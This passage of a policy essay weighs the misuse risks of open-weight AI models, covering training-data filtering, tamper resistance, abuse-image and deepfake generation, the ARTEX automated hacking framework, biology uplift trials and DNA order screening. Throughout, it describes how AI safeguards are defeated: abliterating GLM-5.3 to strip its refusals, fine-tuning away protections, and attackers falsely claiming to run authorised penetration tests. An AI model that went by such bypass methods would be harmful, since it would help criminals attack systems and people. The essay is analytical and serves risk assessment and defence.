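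Hacking overlaps far more with skills that people want. To find a security flaw, a model must read a program, work out what it does and notice where it could fail, which is also how a programmer fixes bugs. To build an exploit, it must write code, run it, study the error and try again. A developer could filter out hacking manuals, but the model would still learn most of these skills from ordinary code, and removing that code would ruin the model for its main commercial use. Defenders also need models that understand attacks, as Hugging Face's staff did in July. Later training makes filtering even less effective, because a model can learn to hack by trial and error, as GLM-5.3 did, even if no document in its training data describes the skill.

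GRAM's cybersecurity module doesn't yet show otherwise, because Roland and colleagues trained it on research papers and measured how well the model predicted similar papers, not whether it could break into computer systems. They acknowledge that harmful and useful skills may be impossible to separate cleanly where they overlap heavily. Casper and colleagues also list the overlap between offensive hacking and defensive security as an open question for filtering.

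Filtering also does little about bad behaviour that needs no special knowledge. Researchers who removed toxic text from training data found that the models were sometimes easier to push into harmful behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that a model needs precise facts to explain a laboratory method but almost none to insult someone. The effect of filtering may also depend on how the developer builds the filter, since Casper and colleagues note that OpenAI's biology filtering for gpt-oss was ineffective.

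### When the user supplies the missing text

A filtered model lacks certain knowledge, but it can still summarise a scientific paper and answer questions about it if a user provides the paper or connects the model to a search tool that finds it.

O'Brien and colleagues tested filtered models with 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers. The models did well when they could see the relevant summary. Adding circuit breaking prevented this by disrupting the models' processing of the text itself. But no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

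It is uncertain how much this helps an attacker. Someone who already has the right paper could read it without the model, though a beginner might not understand it. Finding the paper may be harder. Human experts search their own field better than outsiders do, and a model that knows no virology might also search badly or fail to notice that a source is wrong. Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of this in large models. Filtering might therefore hinder a beginner who depends on the model to find and judge information, but do little to stop a trained biologist who can do both unaided.

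### Closed models break too

People also get past the safeguards of closed models. Bengio and colleagues report that in late 2025 a skilled attacker with ten tries could still do so about half the time. If each try had the same independent chance *p* of working:

*1 − (1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.5, so p ≈ 7%*

Real attackers learn from their failures, so their later attempts probably do better than their first. They also share what works. One public competition produced more than 60,000 successful attacks.

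Closed models have an advantage in the number of layers an attacker has to get through. Suppose that a model wrongly answers 30% of harmful requests, a filter misses 10% of those answers, and monitoring misses 20% of what gets past the filter. If the layers fail independently:

*0.3 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.6% of requests succeed unnoticed*

These figures are only illustrative, and real layers often fail together because a cleverly worded request can get past all of them. But once the weights are public, an attacker can remove all three layers and only needs to do so once. An attacker using a closed service has to get past them repeatedly, and each failed attempt gives the company a chance to notice.

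The company can then retrain the filter and protect every customer the same day. That works only if somebody follows up the warning signs, and the hacker in Addis Ababa carried on after the models flagged his requests. A repair also can't take back an answer that someone has already received. Repairs therefore help most against crimes that take many sessions or that many people commit, and least when a single answer could provide the missing step in making a weapon.

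Closed models lose some of this advantage when companies let customers fine-tune them. Casper and colleagues note that several demonstrations of tampering used such services. Companies can inspect customers' training examples and reject suspicious ones, but they can't yet reliably recognise disguised harmful examples.

Developers of closed models can also filter training data. Filtering would limit what a thief gained by stealing the weights, and a company could give trusted users the missing knowledge through a restricted library of documents. A filtered model readily uses whatever text it is given, which is a weakness after release but would be useful here.

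### What remains unsolved

In a journal review published in March 2026, Casper and colleagues set out 16 open technical problems. The most basic is whether anyone can make tampering hard enough to matter. With enough data, people can undo the safeguards of any open-weight model, so a defence can only make this harder. The best defences so far resist thousands of steps of fine-tuning, but running that many steps may take only minutes of work and tens of dollars. Nobody knows how much the difficulty of finding suitable training data adds to the protection.

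Researchers also can't predict what a model will learn from a given set of documents. The model might develop a dangerous ability by combining information that looks harmless in each document, and larger models, which learn more from each example, may need stricter filters. Filters must work in every language and on images as well as text. If a filter fails, the developer may find out only after an expensive training run, and would then have to start again.

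Researchers also have not agreed on which attacks a safeguard should withstand or how to measure its resistance, which they variously report in training steps, tokens, computing power and effort. People can alter a model in many ways besides fine-tuning, such as merging it with another model or cutting parts out, and a defence that survives one alteration may fail against another. A developer can therefore truthfully call a model tamper-resistant after testing it only against attacks weaker than most attackers could carry out.

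A developer could avoid some of these problems by publishing most of a model and keeping a few layers on its own servers, so that nobody could run the whole model without permission. Casper and colleagues treat this as a possible stage before full release. But attackers might be able to reconstruct the missing layers, and constantly sending data between the two parts would slow the model down. Users would also lose the privacy and independence that draw many of them to open weights.

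Even a lasting safeguard would protect only the models whose developers used it, so a single developer who disagreed could still undermine the others' efforts to prevent misuse. Filtering took less than 1% of training compute in O'Brien's experiment, so governments could ask for it without shutting out smaller developers. Companies that sell to biologists would have the strongest reason to refuse such a request.

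## What attackers and abusers have done with open models

Real misuse is harder to count than results from researchers' tests, but known cases bear more directly on whether the people who did harm needed published weights or could have used a closed model just as well. The evidence is clearest for sexual abuse images.

### Sexual abuse images and deepfakes

In August 2022, Stability AI and its partners published the weights of Stable Diffusion, an image generator that runs on a gaming computer. About a year later, the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds child sexual abuse images online and gets them taken down, studied a dark-web forum where users had posted 20,254 AI-generated images in one month. Its analysts assessed about 11,000 of them and judged nearly 3,000 criminal under British law. The IWF warned that offenders could legally download everything they needed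 and then work offline, where nobody could detect them.

Videos came later and increased much faster. The IWF found 13 AI-generated abuse videos in 2024 and 3,440 in 2025, and it put 65% of the 2025 videos in the most severe legal category. More searching may explain some of the rise, but it is unlikely to explain a 265-fold increase. In July 2025 the charity described offenders fine-tuning freely available video models, sometimes on only a handful of abuse videos.

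Offenders have made new images of a particular child by training open models on abuse material. They depended on open weights because closed services don't let customers do this training.

Much the same technique produces fake nudes of adults. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), an Oxford Internet Institute study by Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, found nearly 35,000 small add-on files on model-sharing sites that each make an image generator reproduce one identifiable person. People had downloaded them almost 15 million times since late 2022. Women were the subjects of 96% of the files, including some Instagram users with small followings. Making such a file takes as few as 20 photographs and about 15 minutes on a home computer. Many of the files had tags or descriptions that pointed to sexual use, but the study didn't count the pictures made with them, so nobody knows how many fake nudes they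 produced.

Some abusers have used closed models. Around New Year 2026, users of the social network X asked Grok, xAI's closed model, to undress people in photographs, and it posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The group's broad definition of "sexualised" included images of people in underwear or swimwear. Even so, a closed model with weak safeguards and millions of users produced abuse on a scale that few people with a home computer could match.

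Governments protested, and X restricted the feature for all users within weeks. Stability AI has no such control over copies of Stable Diffusion.

### What happened when hosts removed models

Stability AI tried to replace its early models with a safer one, Stable Diffusion 2.0, released in November 2022. It filtered explicit pictures out of the training data, but many users disliked the results and stayed with version 1.5, which they already had. In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that a dataset behind version 1.5 contained links to more than a thousand confirmed images of child abuse, and urged hosts to stop distributing versions that lacked safeguards. Runway, which had published version 1.5, deleted it from Hugging Face in August 2024, but another account on the site then offered a copy.

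Civitai, the site with most of the add-ons in the Oxford study, banned models of real people in May 2025 under pressure from payment companies, but users had already saved many of the files. In July the news site 404 Media found more than 5,000 of them on Hugging Face. That is far fewer than the 35,000 in the Oxford study, so the ban probably made most of these files harder to find. But the two counts used different methods, and neither includes copies that people keep on their own computers.

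Authorities have had more success against businesses that sell the pictures. In August 2024 San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 "undressing" websites, which had drawn more than 200 million visits in six months. By mid-2025 ten of the sites were offline or closed to Californians. The city blamed open-source image models that people had adapted for pornography. Most customers of such sites never handle a model themselves, so a teenager who wants a fake nude of a classmate may give up when the site disappears. Closing the sites does not stop an offender who already runs Stable Diffusion at home.

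### Lambert's prediction and "Black October"

People disagree about whether open models have done much harm in cybersecurity. Nathan Lambert's October 2026 posts are a useful test because he said what would prove him wrong. On 6 October, 39 days after Z.AI published GLM-5.3, he argued that the world would have been "fine" if Mythos had leaked. He expected such a leak to accelerate existing trouble and cause more incidents, but not to create a new level of risk. He also treated the warnings about open weights as a testable prediction that current open models would cripple computer infrastructure in unprecedented ways.

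Blanco (2026), summarising the post for the web host Donweb, adds that Lambert thought the public record linked most existing attacks to closed models. Lambert also said he had much to learn about cybersecurity and that a real answer would take years.

The worst and best-known flaw of "Black October", later that month, was in PHP, a programming language that runs a large share of the world's websites. It let an attacker take over the computer behind any site that lacked the fix. Mowshowitz (2026), in *The Hackening*, reports that several groups found the flaw with GPT-5.6 Sol, a closed OpenAI model, and that the fix became public more than six hours too early. The researchers who found the flaw reported it. Attackers could use an open model to build an exploit from the fix, but the discovery is not evidence about open weights.

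On 30 October Lambert asked whether he had been wrong. He first checked whether anyone had predicted a disaster. He found the podcaster Rob Wiblin saying in April that Mythos in criminal hands would be "an actual disaster", and Anthropic writing that the fallout "could be severe". He had more sympathy for Mowshowitz's forecast of "chaos", though he thought the chaos had so far affected only companies that run large digital products.

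Lambert then distinguished between technology companies having to work much harder, which he saw plenty of, and public infrastructure failing. To show why infrastructure failures are harder to cause, he cited Epoch AI's Firefox exploit, which works only if the attacker also gets somebody to visit a prepared website. He nervously kept most of his view and trusted people to muddle through, though he now thought "fine" suited only people who had already expected a period of turbulence.

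In mid-November, Americans lost access to Microsoft 365, several banks had problems, and the aviation authority stopped flights nationwide for hours. *What is ARTEX?* (Stanton, 2026) found no evidence linking any of these failures to the AI hacking tool that the FBI had just warned about, and officials had not blamed AI or cyberattacks for them.

Lambert's other claim, that little had visibly changed, looks weaker in hindsight. According to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026), software makers were issuing fixes at record rates in late September, but nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. On 3 November, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months* (Martin, 2026) still reported no matching rise in exploitation. Three weeks later, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which follows attacks more closely than almost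 anyone outside the intelligence agencies, announced that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. By that account, the rise had begun before Lambert looked and found little. Someone who checks the public record a month after a release should therefore expect to find little, whether or not the release was harmless.

### The attacks of autumn 2026

In June, a security consultant told Axios that people on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get GLM-5.2 to help with hacking (*China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, 2026). But the attacks officials described later in the year centred on a program rather than a particular model.

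ARTEX is an open-source tool for penetration testing, in which a company pays someone to attack its systems and report the weaknesses. It connects to almost any language model and uses it to run a team of agents that scout a network, break in and copy data. A Chinese security engineer published it in the summer of 2026, and the FBI says criminals were using it by August. Greig (2026), in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*, cites the bureau's finding that some attackers gained privileged access less than three hours after choosing a target. Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026), which reprints the alert, describes two of the larger cases. Thieves took personal information on about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. Other attackers got into a backup service run by the software company ConnectWise, then tried to sign in to accounts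 on more than 2,250 of its customers' systems.

In the best-documented campaign, which began on 17 October, a China-linked group that the security company CrowdStrike calls Vapor Panda attacked more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries within 11 days. The Hacker News' *Chinese Hackers Use AI-Powered ARTEX to Target Over 200 Organizations Worldwide* (2026) reports evidence of further activity after the break-in at nine of these organisations. *ARTEX at Scale* (Trent, 2026) describes a human operator who directed a hierarchy of agents. The agents shared what they learned, tried another route when blocked, and avoided machines with good monitoring software. In one intrusion, they read about 1.4 billion tokens for planning alone.

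Price matters at that volume. At an assumed 10 cents per million tokens, 1.4 billion tokens cost $140, and at $5 per million they cost $7,000. The FBI found that most of the attacker-controlled ARTEX installations it examined ran Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's Flash family. Greig quotes the FBI's explanation that the models are capable and cheap, and that they show a "lack of observable guardrails" when the user presents the work as penetration testing.

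That finding does not settle whether open weights mattered, because DeepSeek both publishes its models' weights and sells access to the models over the internet, and the FBI did not say which route the attackers took. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) says the group used DeepSeek "and another commercial LLM", which would be consistent with the group paying for both. If the attackers bought access from DeepSeek, a closed model with the same price and weak refusals would have worked equally well for them. They could still have switched to the open weights if DeepSeek had closed their accounts.

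Attackers' choice of model also matters for release thresholds. GLM-5.3 was the strongest open model for hacking when the campaigns began to spread, but most attackers in the FBI's sample preferred cheaper models, so a rule that kept GLM-5.3 private would not have affected them.

*UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that on 24 November the NCSC blamed the rise on hacking frameworks such as ARTEX combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", who sell access to other companies' models. The agency did not say how many attackers used open models and how many used resellers. It found that the frameworks worked faster and more thoroughly than people and cost little to run, but exploited no new kinds of weakness. Their activity was also conspicuous, which helps defenders detect them. The agency thought good ordinary security would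 have prevented nearly everything it had seen.

On 5 December, the FBI extended its warning about ARTEX to all tools like it. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) reports that attackers had been using them to target governments, police forces and critical infrastructure worldwide since at least October, and that people still chose the targets and supervised the work. Constantin (2026), in *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*, adds that the bureau listed 102 internet addresses for defenders to check and wanted defenders to contain intrusions automatically. The FBI did not name victims or say how many incidents there were, so readers cannot tell from the warning how large the problem is or how much of it involved open models.

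As with the image sites, removing ARTEX's code did not stop its spread. Its developer denied responsibility for the crimes and took the code off GitHub in October, but other people had already copied it, and somebody was selling a commercial version. ThreatRoundup mentions a search of internet records that found 8,427 exposed ARTEX control panels between June and late November. Some belong to researchers and legitimate testers, but 90% of the panels first appeared after the removal.

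### Attacks with closed models

Criminals and spies had used closed models for the same purposes a year earlier. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that one criminal had used its Claude Code tool to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them. In November it reported that a Chinese state-backed group had used the same tool against about 30 targets and succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80–90% of the work. The group had told Claude that it worked for a security company carrying out authorised tests, and the hacker in Addis Ababa told closed models a similar story. These cases show that attackers did not have to wait for capable open-weight models.

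Attackers can use closed models through other people's accounts. In July 2026, Saxe expected them to avoid relying on closed models because dedicated teams would watch and block them, which has proved only partly right. Greig reports that Amazon found groups using ARTEX to steal the digital keys that companies use to pay for AI models. The groups then ran their agents on the stolen keys to find more keys. When a provider notices and cancels a stolen key, it cuts off the victim's account, and the thief switches to another key.

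Saxe was closer with a June prediction that a black market would grow up around hosted copies of open models. By October some of this trade was being conducted openly. The notes to *Kimi K3.1 Pro, the new cyber reality, and Muse musings* (Lambert, 2026), a podcast with Florian Brand, link to two services that sell access to "abliterated" models, whose weights have been edited to suppress refusals. Blanco reports that Anthropic's testers used about $4,400 worth of computing to abliterate GLM-5.3 on their first attempt. Refusals on one standard test fell from over 90% to about 3%, with almost no loss of ability. Several developers published their own abliterated versions within days. Customers of the hosted services don't need hardware or skill, and nobody could offer these services without the weights.

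### Why misuse of open models goes uncounted

The developer of a closed model can investigate misuse from its own records and publish a report. A downloaded model leaves the developer no such records, so investigators see the break-in or the picture and usually can't tell which model helped to make it. The public record therefore reflects two things at once:

*reported cases = actual cases × chance that someone identifies the model*

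The second factor can outweigh the first. These figures are invented for illustration:

| Model used | Actual attacks | Chance of identification | Reported attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | 300 | 30% | 90 |
| Open, run privately | 1,000 | 1% | 10 |

A reader of the reports would conclude that closed models were behind 90% of attacks, even though open models were behind 77%. Lambert observed in early October that closed models account for most documented attacks. We would expect that in this scenario, but also if attackers really did prefer closed models, so his observation is poor evidence either way.

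Differences in what companies disclose also distort the record. Anthropic publishes detailed accounts of the misuse it catches, so Claude appears in the record more often than models from companies that catch as much misuse but don't report it.

The FBI's study of ARTEX installations is better evidence because it did not depend on any developer's records. It is also biased, however, because investigators are more likely to reach the servers of careless attackers than those of careful groups that keep everything on a private network. Those careful groups have the most reason to run their own models.

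Abuse images are easier than hacks to trace to a particular model because offenders reveal which tools they use. They discuss models on forums, swap add-on files, and leave both models and add-ons on computers that police later seize. People who make celebrity deepfakes post the add-on files on public sites under the victim's name. Hackers have less reason to share, and a successful break-in looks much the same whichever model they used to plan it.

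### Data that would separate the two effects

Attacks might have risen in the autumn because weights were public, or because all models had improved and someone had written a convenient program to run them. Incident reports could help distinguish these explanations if they recorded which model the attacker used and how the attacker got access to it.

| How the attacker reached the model | Would withholding the weights have closed this route? |
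|---|---|
| Own computer or rented chips | Yes |
| A service that sells an altered copy | Yes |
| The developer's own service | No |
| A stolen key or reseller for a closed model | No |

Restricting open models doesn't prevent an attack if the attacker would have carried it out another way. So investigators would also need to know whether the attacker had tried a closed model first and what happened. They can sometimes learn this from seized computers and chat logs.

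With enough such reports, researchers could compare the months before and after a major release of weights:

*estimated effect = change in attacks through open routes − change in attacks through closed routes*

The second term represents the effect of better models and tools on attacks in general. The comparison is misleading if attackers merely switch from closed models to open ones. If 50 attackers switch and nobody else changes, the formula gives an effect of 100 attacks even though the total is the same, so researchers would also have to report the total.

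The effect of GLM-5.3's release on 28 August is hard to isolate because ARTEX was spreading in the same weeks, but the weaknesses that attackers exploited help to separate the two. GLM-5.3 stood out for building new exploits, whereas ARTEX made it cheap to try familiar weaknesses on hundreds of targets. The NCSC found that attackers exploited nothing novel, which suggests that ARTEX and cheap models were the main cause, at least up to late November. A surge of attacks that turned new patches into exploits within a day or two would point towards GLM-5.3 instead.

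Companies that host open models could supply some of the missing numbers now. They run the same weights that attackers can download, and those that monitor their customers know how many they have cut off for hacking. If these hosts and the developers of closed models published misuse per million requests, using a shared definition of misuse, researchers could at least compare open and closed models where use is monitored, and estimate unmonitored misuse from seized machines.

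## Whether open models help people make biological weapons

Investigators have counted some of the hacks and abuse images made with AI, but they have no such record for biological weapons because no AI-assisted attack is publicly known. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (2026) treats the first major attack of this kind as still to come. The closest available record is from a closed model. In September 2026 Anthropic described five cases in which scientists had used Claude for worrying biological research. Gounder's *Anthropic report* (2026) points out that the company blocked them voluntarily and that there is no legal backstop. If the scientists had used a downloaded model, no company would have seen the conversations.

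The evidence on biology therefore comes almost entirely from experiments. Most of them measure uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with a model's help than without it.

### The dispute over tacit knowledge

People who doubt that AI can help much usually point to tacit knowledge, which is skill that people learn through practice and find hard to write down. Someone can read a perfect description of how to ride a bicycle and still fall off. If making a pathogen depends on such skill, a model that produces text is of little use to a beginner, whether or not its weights are public.

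Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, reply that "tacit knowledge" covers skills that vary widely in difficulty. They write for SecureBio, a non-profit that studies risks from biotechnology. Researchers divide tacit knowledge into judgement that experts could write down but mostly haven't, muscle memory, and know-how spread across a team. A model might supply some of the unwritten judgement, but it can't supply muscle memory. Jia and colleagues think it is more useful to ask how long each skill takes to learn.

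| Laboratory skill | Time to learn |
|---|---|
| Basic manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Carrying out a written procedure in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a procedure to local conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that no document covers | Years |

They accept that expert judgement is a barrier, but argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only foundational skills. They cite the roughly 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedicine that American universities awarded in 2022, and the 7,500 students who enter an international competition to engineer living things each year. These numbers show that ordinary people can learn laboratory work. But those students had teachers, working equipment and legal supplies, so their success doesn't show that someone could learn it alone and in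 secret.

### Active Site's laboratory trial

The best direct evidence comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), a study by the research group Active Site. The study randomly assigned 153 people with very little laboratory experience to use either AI models and the internet (77 people) or the internet alone (76 people). Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus as a stand-in. Staff told them the goals but not how to reach them.

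The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3. All the models were closed, but the developers' safety classifiers were off, so participants could get roughly the same help as from an open-weight model of equal ability.

Four people in the AI group completed the three central tasks (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the internet group, a difference that just missed the usual standard of statistical significance. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have made success somewhat less likely or more than twice as likely.

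The trial was too small to settle the matter because the tasks were much harder than expected. Its planners had assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would finish. So few people did that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing. There were also signs that AI helped people make partial progress, since the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked.

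Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which fits the idea that people learn manual skills best by watching. These beginners also had one advantage over an attacker, who would have to obtain the laboratory and materials that Active Site supplied.

### Wrong advice

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, with colleagues at SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, went through the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (2026), they found a cause other than hands-on skill, though many readers had taken the result as proof that skill was the obstacle.

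They looked at the task of assembling DNA, which starts with a decision that needs no manual skill: which of the supplied pieces to use, and how to join them. The original data credited 56 people in the AI group with requesting the right pieces. But many had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people used both the right pieces and the right method in their last attempt, and 12 of them succeeded. In simple form:

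*chance of success = chance of a correct plan × chance of carrying it out*

Of the 77 people in the AI group, 38% had a sound plan and 41% of those carried it out, so 16% succeeded overall. In the original count, 56 people appeared to have a sound plan, and only 12 of them (21%) carried it out. But the models had often given wrong advice, so a lack of practical skill explains less of the failure than it first seemed.

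If better advice had given all 77 a correct plan and 41% had carried it out, about 32 would have succeeded instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because people who chose the right pieces may also have been more careful in the laboratory. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes they found, and that the 2025 models did much worse with badly worded questions. They expect that a new trial could show more uplift, but better answers from models are not yet evidence that people would do better in the laboratory.

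### Trials without a laboratory

Beginners gain much more from AI on written and computer tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), a study by Scale AI and SecureBio, gave 57 novices tasks from eight tests of biology relevant to weapons. Ten people without a scientific background answered the written questions, sometimes with AI and sometimes without. The other 47, who could program, each did the longer computer tasks either with AI or without it. They could spend up to 13 hours on the hardest tasks, and the AI users could consult several closed models, mostly from the same generation as those in Active Site's trial.

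AI raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, multiplying the odds of a correct answer by 4.16 (95% interval, 2.63 to 6.87). On a test about human pathogens, novices scored 41.3% with AI and 10.4% without, while experts who had only the internet scored 31%. Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four tests that had an expert score.

The comparison somewhat favors the novices, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The written results also come from only ten people. In one long virology task, the researchers gave everyone the key scientific paper, and the AI users did no better than the others (53.4% compared with 58.2%). Zhang and colleagues suspect that participants got from the paper much of the help the models would have provided, though mistakes in running the task make this result less reliable.

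These findings are consistent with Active Site's. A written test measures whether someone can produce a correct plan, while a laboratory trial also measures whether they can carry it out. Written tests also provide clear questions in technical language, whereas a beginner in a laboratory has to work out what to ask and notice when the answer is wrong. Even in the written study, the models often scored higher alone than when a novice was using them. In Active Site's trial, people who used AI more did no better at growing cells.

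Zhang and colleagues also found that 89.6% of the AI users gave no sign of trouble with the models' safeguards. Closed models already helped with these tasks in 2025, so publishing the weights of an equally good model would have given people little extra help. However, the tasks had legitimate uses, and the safeguards might have been harder to get past if users had explicitly asked for help with a weapon.

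### OpenAI's study of gpt-oss

OpenAI carried out the most thorough published attempt to find out how dangerous an open-weight model could become in the hands of an attacker. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), before releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025 the company asked whether an attacker could train the model to "High" capability, and whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. OpenAI considers a model's capability in biology High if it could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

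For *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, OpenAI's researchers simulated an attacker modifying an open-weight model. The attacker had expert staff and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, but could not build such a model from scratch. The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests until it refused almost none, which did not reduce its general abilities. They then trained it further on biology questions while it searched the web.

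OpenAI compared the altered gpt-oss with o3, a closed OpenAI model whose refusals it had also removed. The altered gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and lower on the rest. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below High capability, and its Safety Advisory Group concluded the same about gpt-oss.

The altered gpt-oss generally did slightly better than other open-weight models. It roughly matched Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 on unwritten laboratory knowledge and was slightly ahead of DeepSeek's R1 at spotting errors in procedures, though it still fell short of human experts at that task. It had a clear lead only in troubleshooting. On four tests run with SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 and three to five points above R1. OpenAI concluded that the release might slightly increase what people could do in biology but would not significantly advance the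 frontier.

The researchers also trained a version for hacking, but the training barely improved its skills. It still performed worse than o3, and none of the models could complete a simulated network attack without hints.

The comparison with other open models probably exaggerated gpt-oss's lead, since OpenAI did not give those models the same harmful training. However, the researchers acknowledge that an attacker with more data or better tools might have got more out of gpt-oss. Gpt-oss also fell short of o3, but o3 was no longer OpenAI's most worrying model. Semafor's *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025) reported in July that the company was treating a newer closed product, ChatGPT Agent, as High capability in biology. The study tested only what the models could answer, not what a person could do with the answers.

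### How small steps add up

Once OpenAI had released gpt-oss, other developers could compare their own models with it. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) judges that releasing this coding model from Meta was unlikely to add to the risk of a catastrophe. Its reason, which is sound for a single release, is that the model scored no higher in biology and chemistry than similar open models, including gpt-oss-120b.

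Over a series of releases, though, small increases can add up. Suppose each developer may publish a model that scores up to *s* points above the best one already available. After *n* releases, the best open model can reach:

*score = starting score + n × s*

If the starting score is 30% and each release adds four points, the tenth model scores 70%, even though each increase was small. OpenAI's researchers warned of this in the gpt-oss study and advised developers to consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk. A fixed limit, like the red lines that Tse and colleagues propose, would stop the increase only if every leading developer observed it.

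### The open models of late 2026

The newest measurements come from Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November with Beam, the company's first open-weight model. Reflection AI compared Beam with 12 other open models, including Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, on tests from SecureBio.

| Test | Human experts | Beam | Best open model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology | 33% | 48.5% | 59.3% (Kimi K3) |
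| Advanced research problems | 14% | 37.9% | 47.9% (Kimi K3) |
| Virology, text questions only | 21.1% | 52% | 56.4% (GLM-5.2) |
| Human pathogens | 31% | 61% | 61% (Beam) |

All 13 models beat the expert score on human pathogens, and the weakest scored 48.3%. In Zhang's study, models working alone averaged 41.1% on an earlier version of that test. So people can now download models that are at least as good on written knowledge as the closed ones beginners used in the 2025 trials.

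Beam's result on human pathogens shows how the baseline for judging new open models moves. Beam scored higher than any other open model on this test, which deals most directly with agents of concern. But GLM-5.2 had already scored 60.7%, and Reflection AI judged Beam's contribution to biological weapons risk "immaterial relative to the open-weight baseline".

Such scores are also becoming less informative. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, found that many test tasks no longer distinguish one model from another. Models had recently improved mostly on the difficult tasks, which in theory matter most for real risks. Two models with nearly equal average scores could therefore differ on those tasks.

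Reflection AI also ran a small trial in which twenty people with no scientific education had five hours to write a plan for making a dangerous virus, ten using Beam and ten using Kimi K3. An expert graded the plans. Nine of the Beam users and eight of the Kimi K3 users scored zero. The Beam group averaged 0.4 points and the Kimi K3 group 6.6, but one Kimi K3 user scored 56, about 85% of that group's total.

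Reflection AI concluded that neither model gives novices material help. The low scores give this some support, but the trial had no group working without AI, so it could not measure uplift. The best result also matters more here than the averages, and with only ten people per group, nobody can tell whether the high scorer was a fluke.

As of early December 2026, no one had published a laboratory trial in which beginners used an open-weight model, or any model released in 2026. Reflection AI says it is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models. Nor has anyone published a trial in which people used a model retrained for harm, the way OpenAI's researchers retrained gpt-oss. The trials described here recruited beginners rather than trained biologists, who could better judge a model's advice and already have the manual skills. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026),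 a review of the field, still treats it as an open question whether an open model gives an attacker more help than published genetic sequences and a search engine do.

### Screening DNA orders

Someone with a good plan still needs materials, and governments and companies can restrict those regardless of which AI model they used. Many laboratories order custom DNA from specialised companies. A company that screens orders compares each requested sequence with known dangerous ones and checks who the customer is, and can then ask questions or refuse the order.

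Adding this step to the earlier formula gives:

*chance of success = correct plan × getting the materials × carrying it out*

If better models raised the chance of a correct plan from 38%, as in Active Site's DNA task, to 100%, keeping the overall chance unchanged would require screening to stop about 62% of the dangerous orders that now get through. Screening would not take models away from the scientists who use them to design vaccines and diagnostic tests, work that the 2026 review counts as a form of biosecurity.

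Gounder describes gaps in screening. It may also miss a laboratory that makes DNA on its own machine instead of ordering it, and it does nothing against someone who already has a dangerous organism. The factors in the formula are not independent, because a model might help a customer disguise an order.

Reflection AI used ten sequences to test whether open models could get DNA orders past screening. Kimi K3 did best, averaging 46.2%, and Beam averaged 27.9%. These scores don't measure how often a real order would get past a company, because other AI models did the grading, nobody ordered any DNA, and the models could run the screening tools themselves. But they do suggest that screening designed for human customers will need to improve as models do. *ABC-Bench* (2026), which introduced the test, recommends that screening be strengthened and that developers suppress this one ability in every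 model, open or closed. Under its proposal, vetted researchers would keep access to some other sensitive laboratory skills.

Companies that sell synthetic DNA can update how they screen orders even after a model's weights are public, and they can use the same model to find out which orders their screening would miss.

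## Whether governments can enforce limits on open weights

A government that wants to keep some weights private needs someone it can give orders to: the developer that trains a model, the sites that host the files, the cloud companies that run them, the businesses and individuals who use them, or the suppliers of the chips. Orders are much easier to enforce against a few large companies than against everyone with a computer. But most of the proposals come from the United States, while the leading open-weight developers are Chinese.

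### Developers

A rule against publishing weights works best when applied to developers, before any copies exist elsewhere. Each frontier developer has offices, bank accounts and customers that a government can reach. The rule does not stop developers in other countries or people who steal the weights. It also keeps some harmless models from the public, and if only one country adopts it, users there may switch to foreign models.

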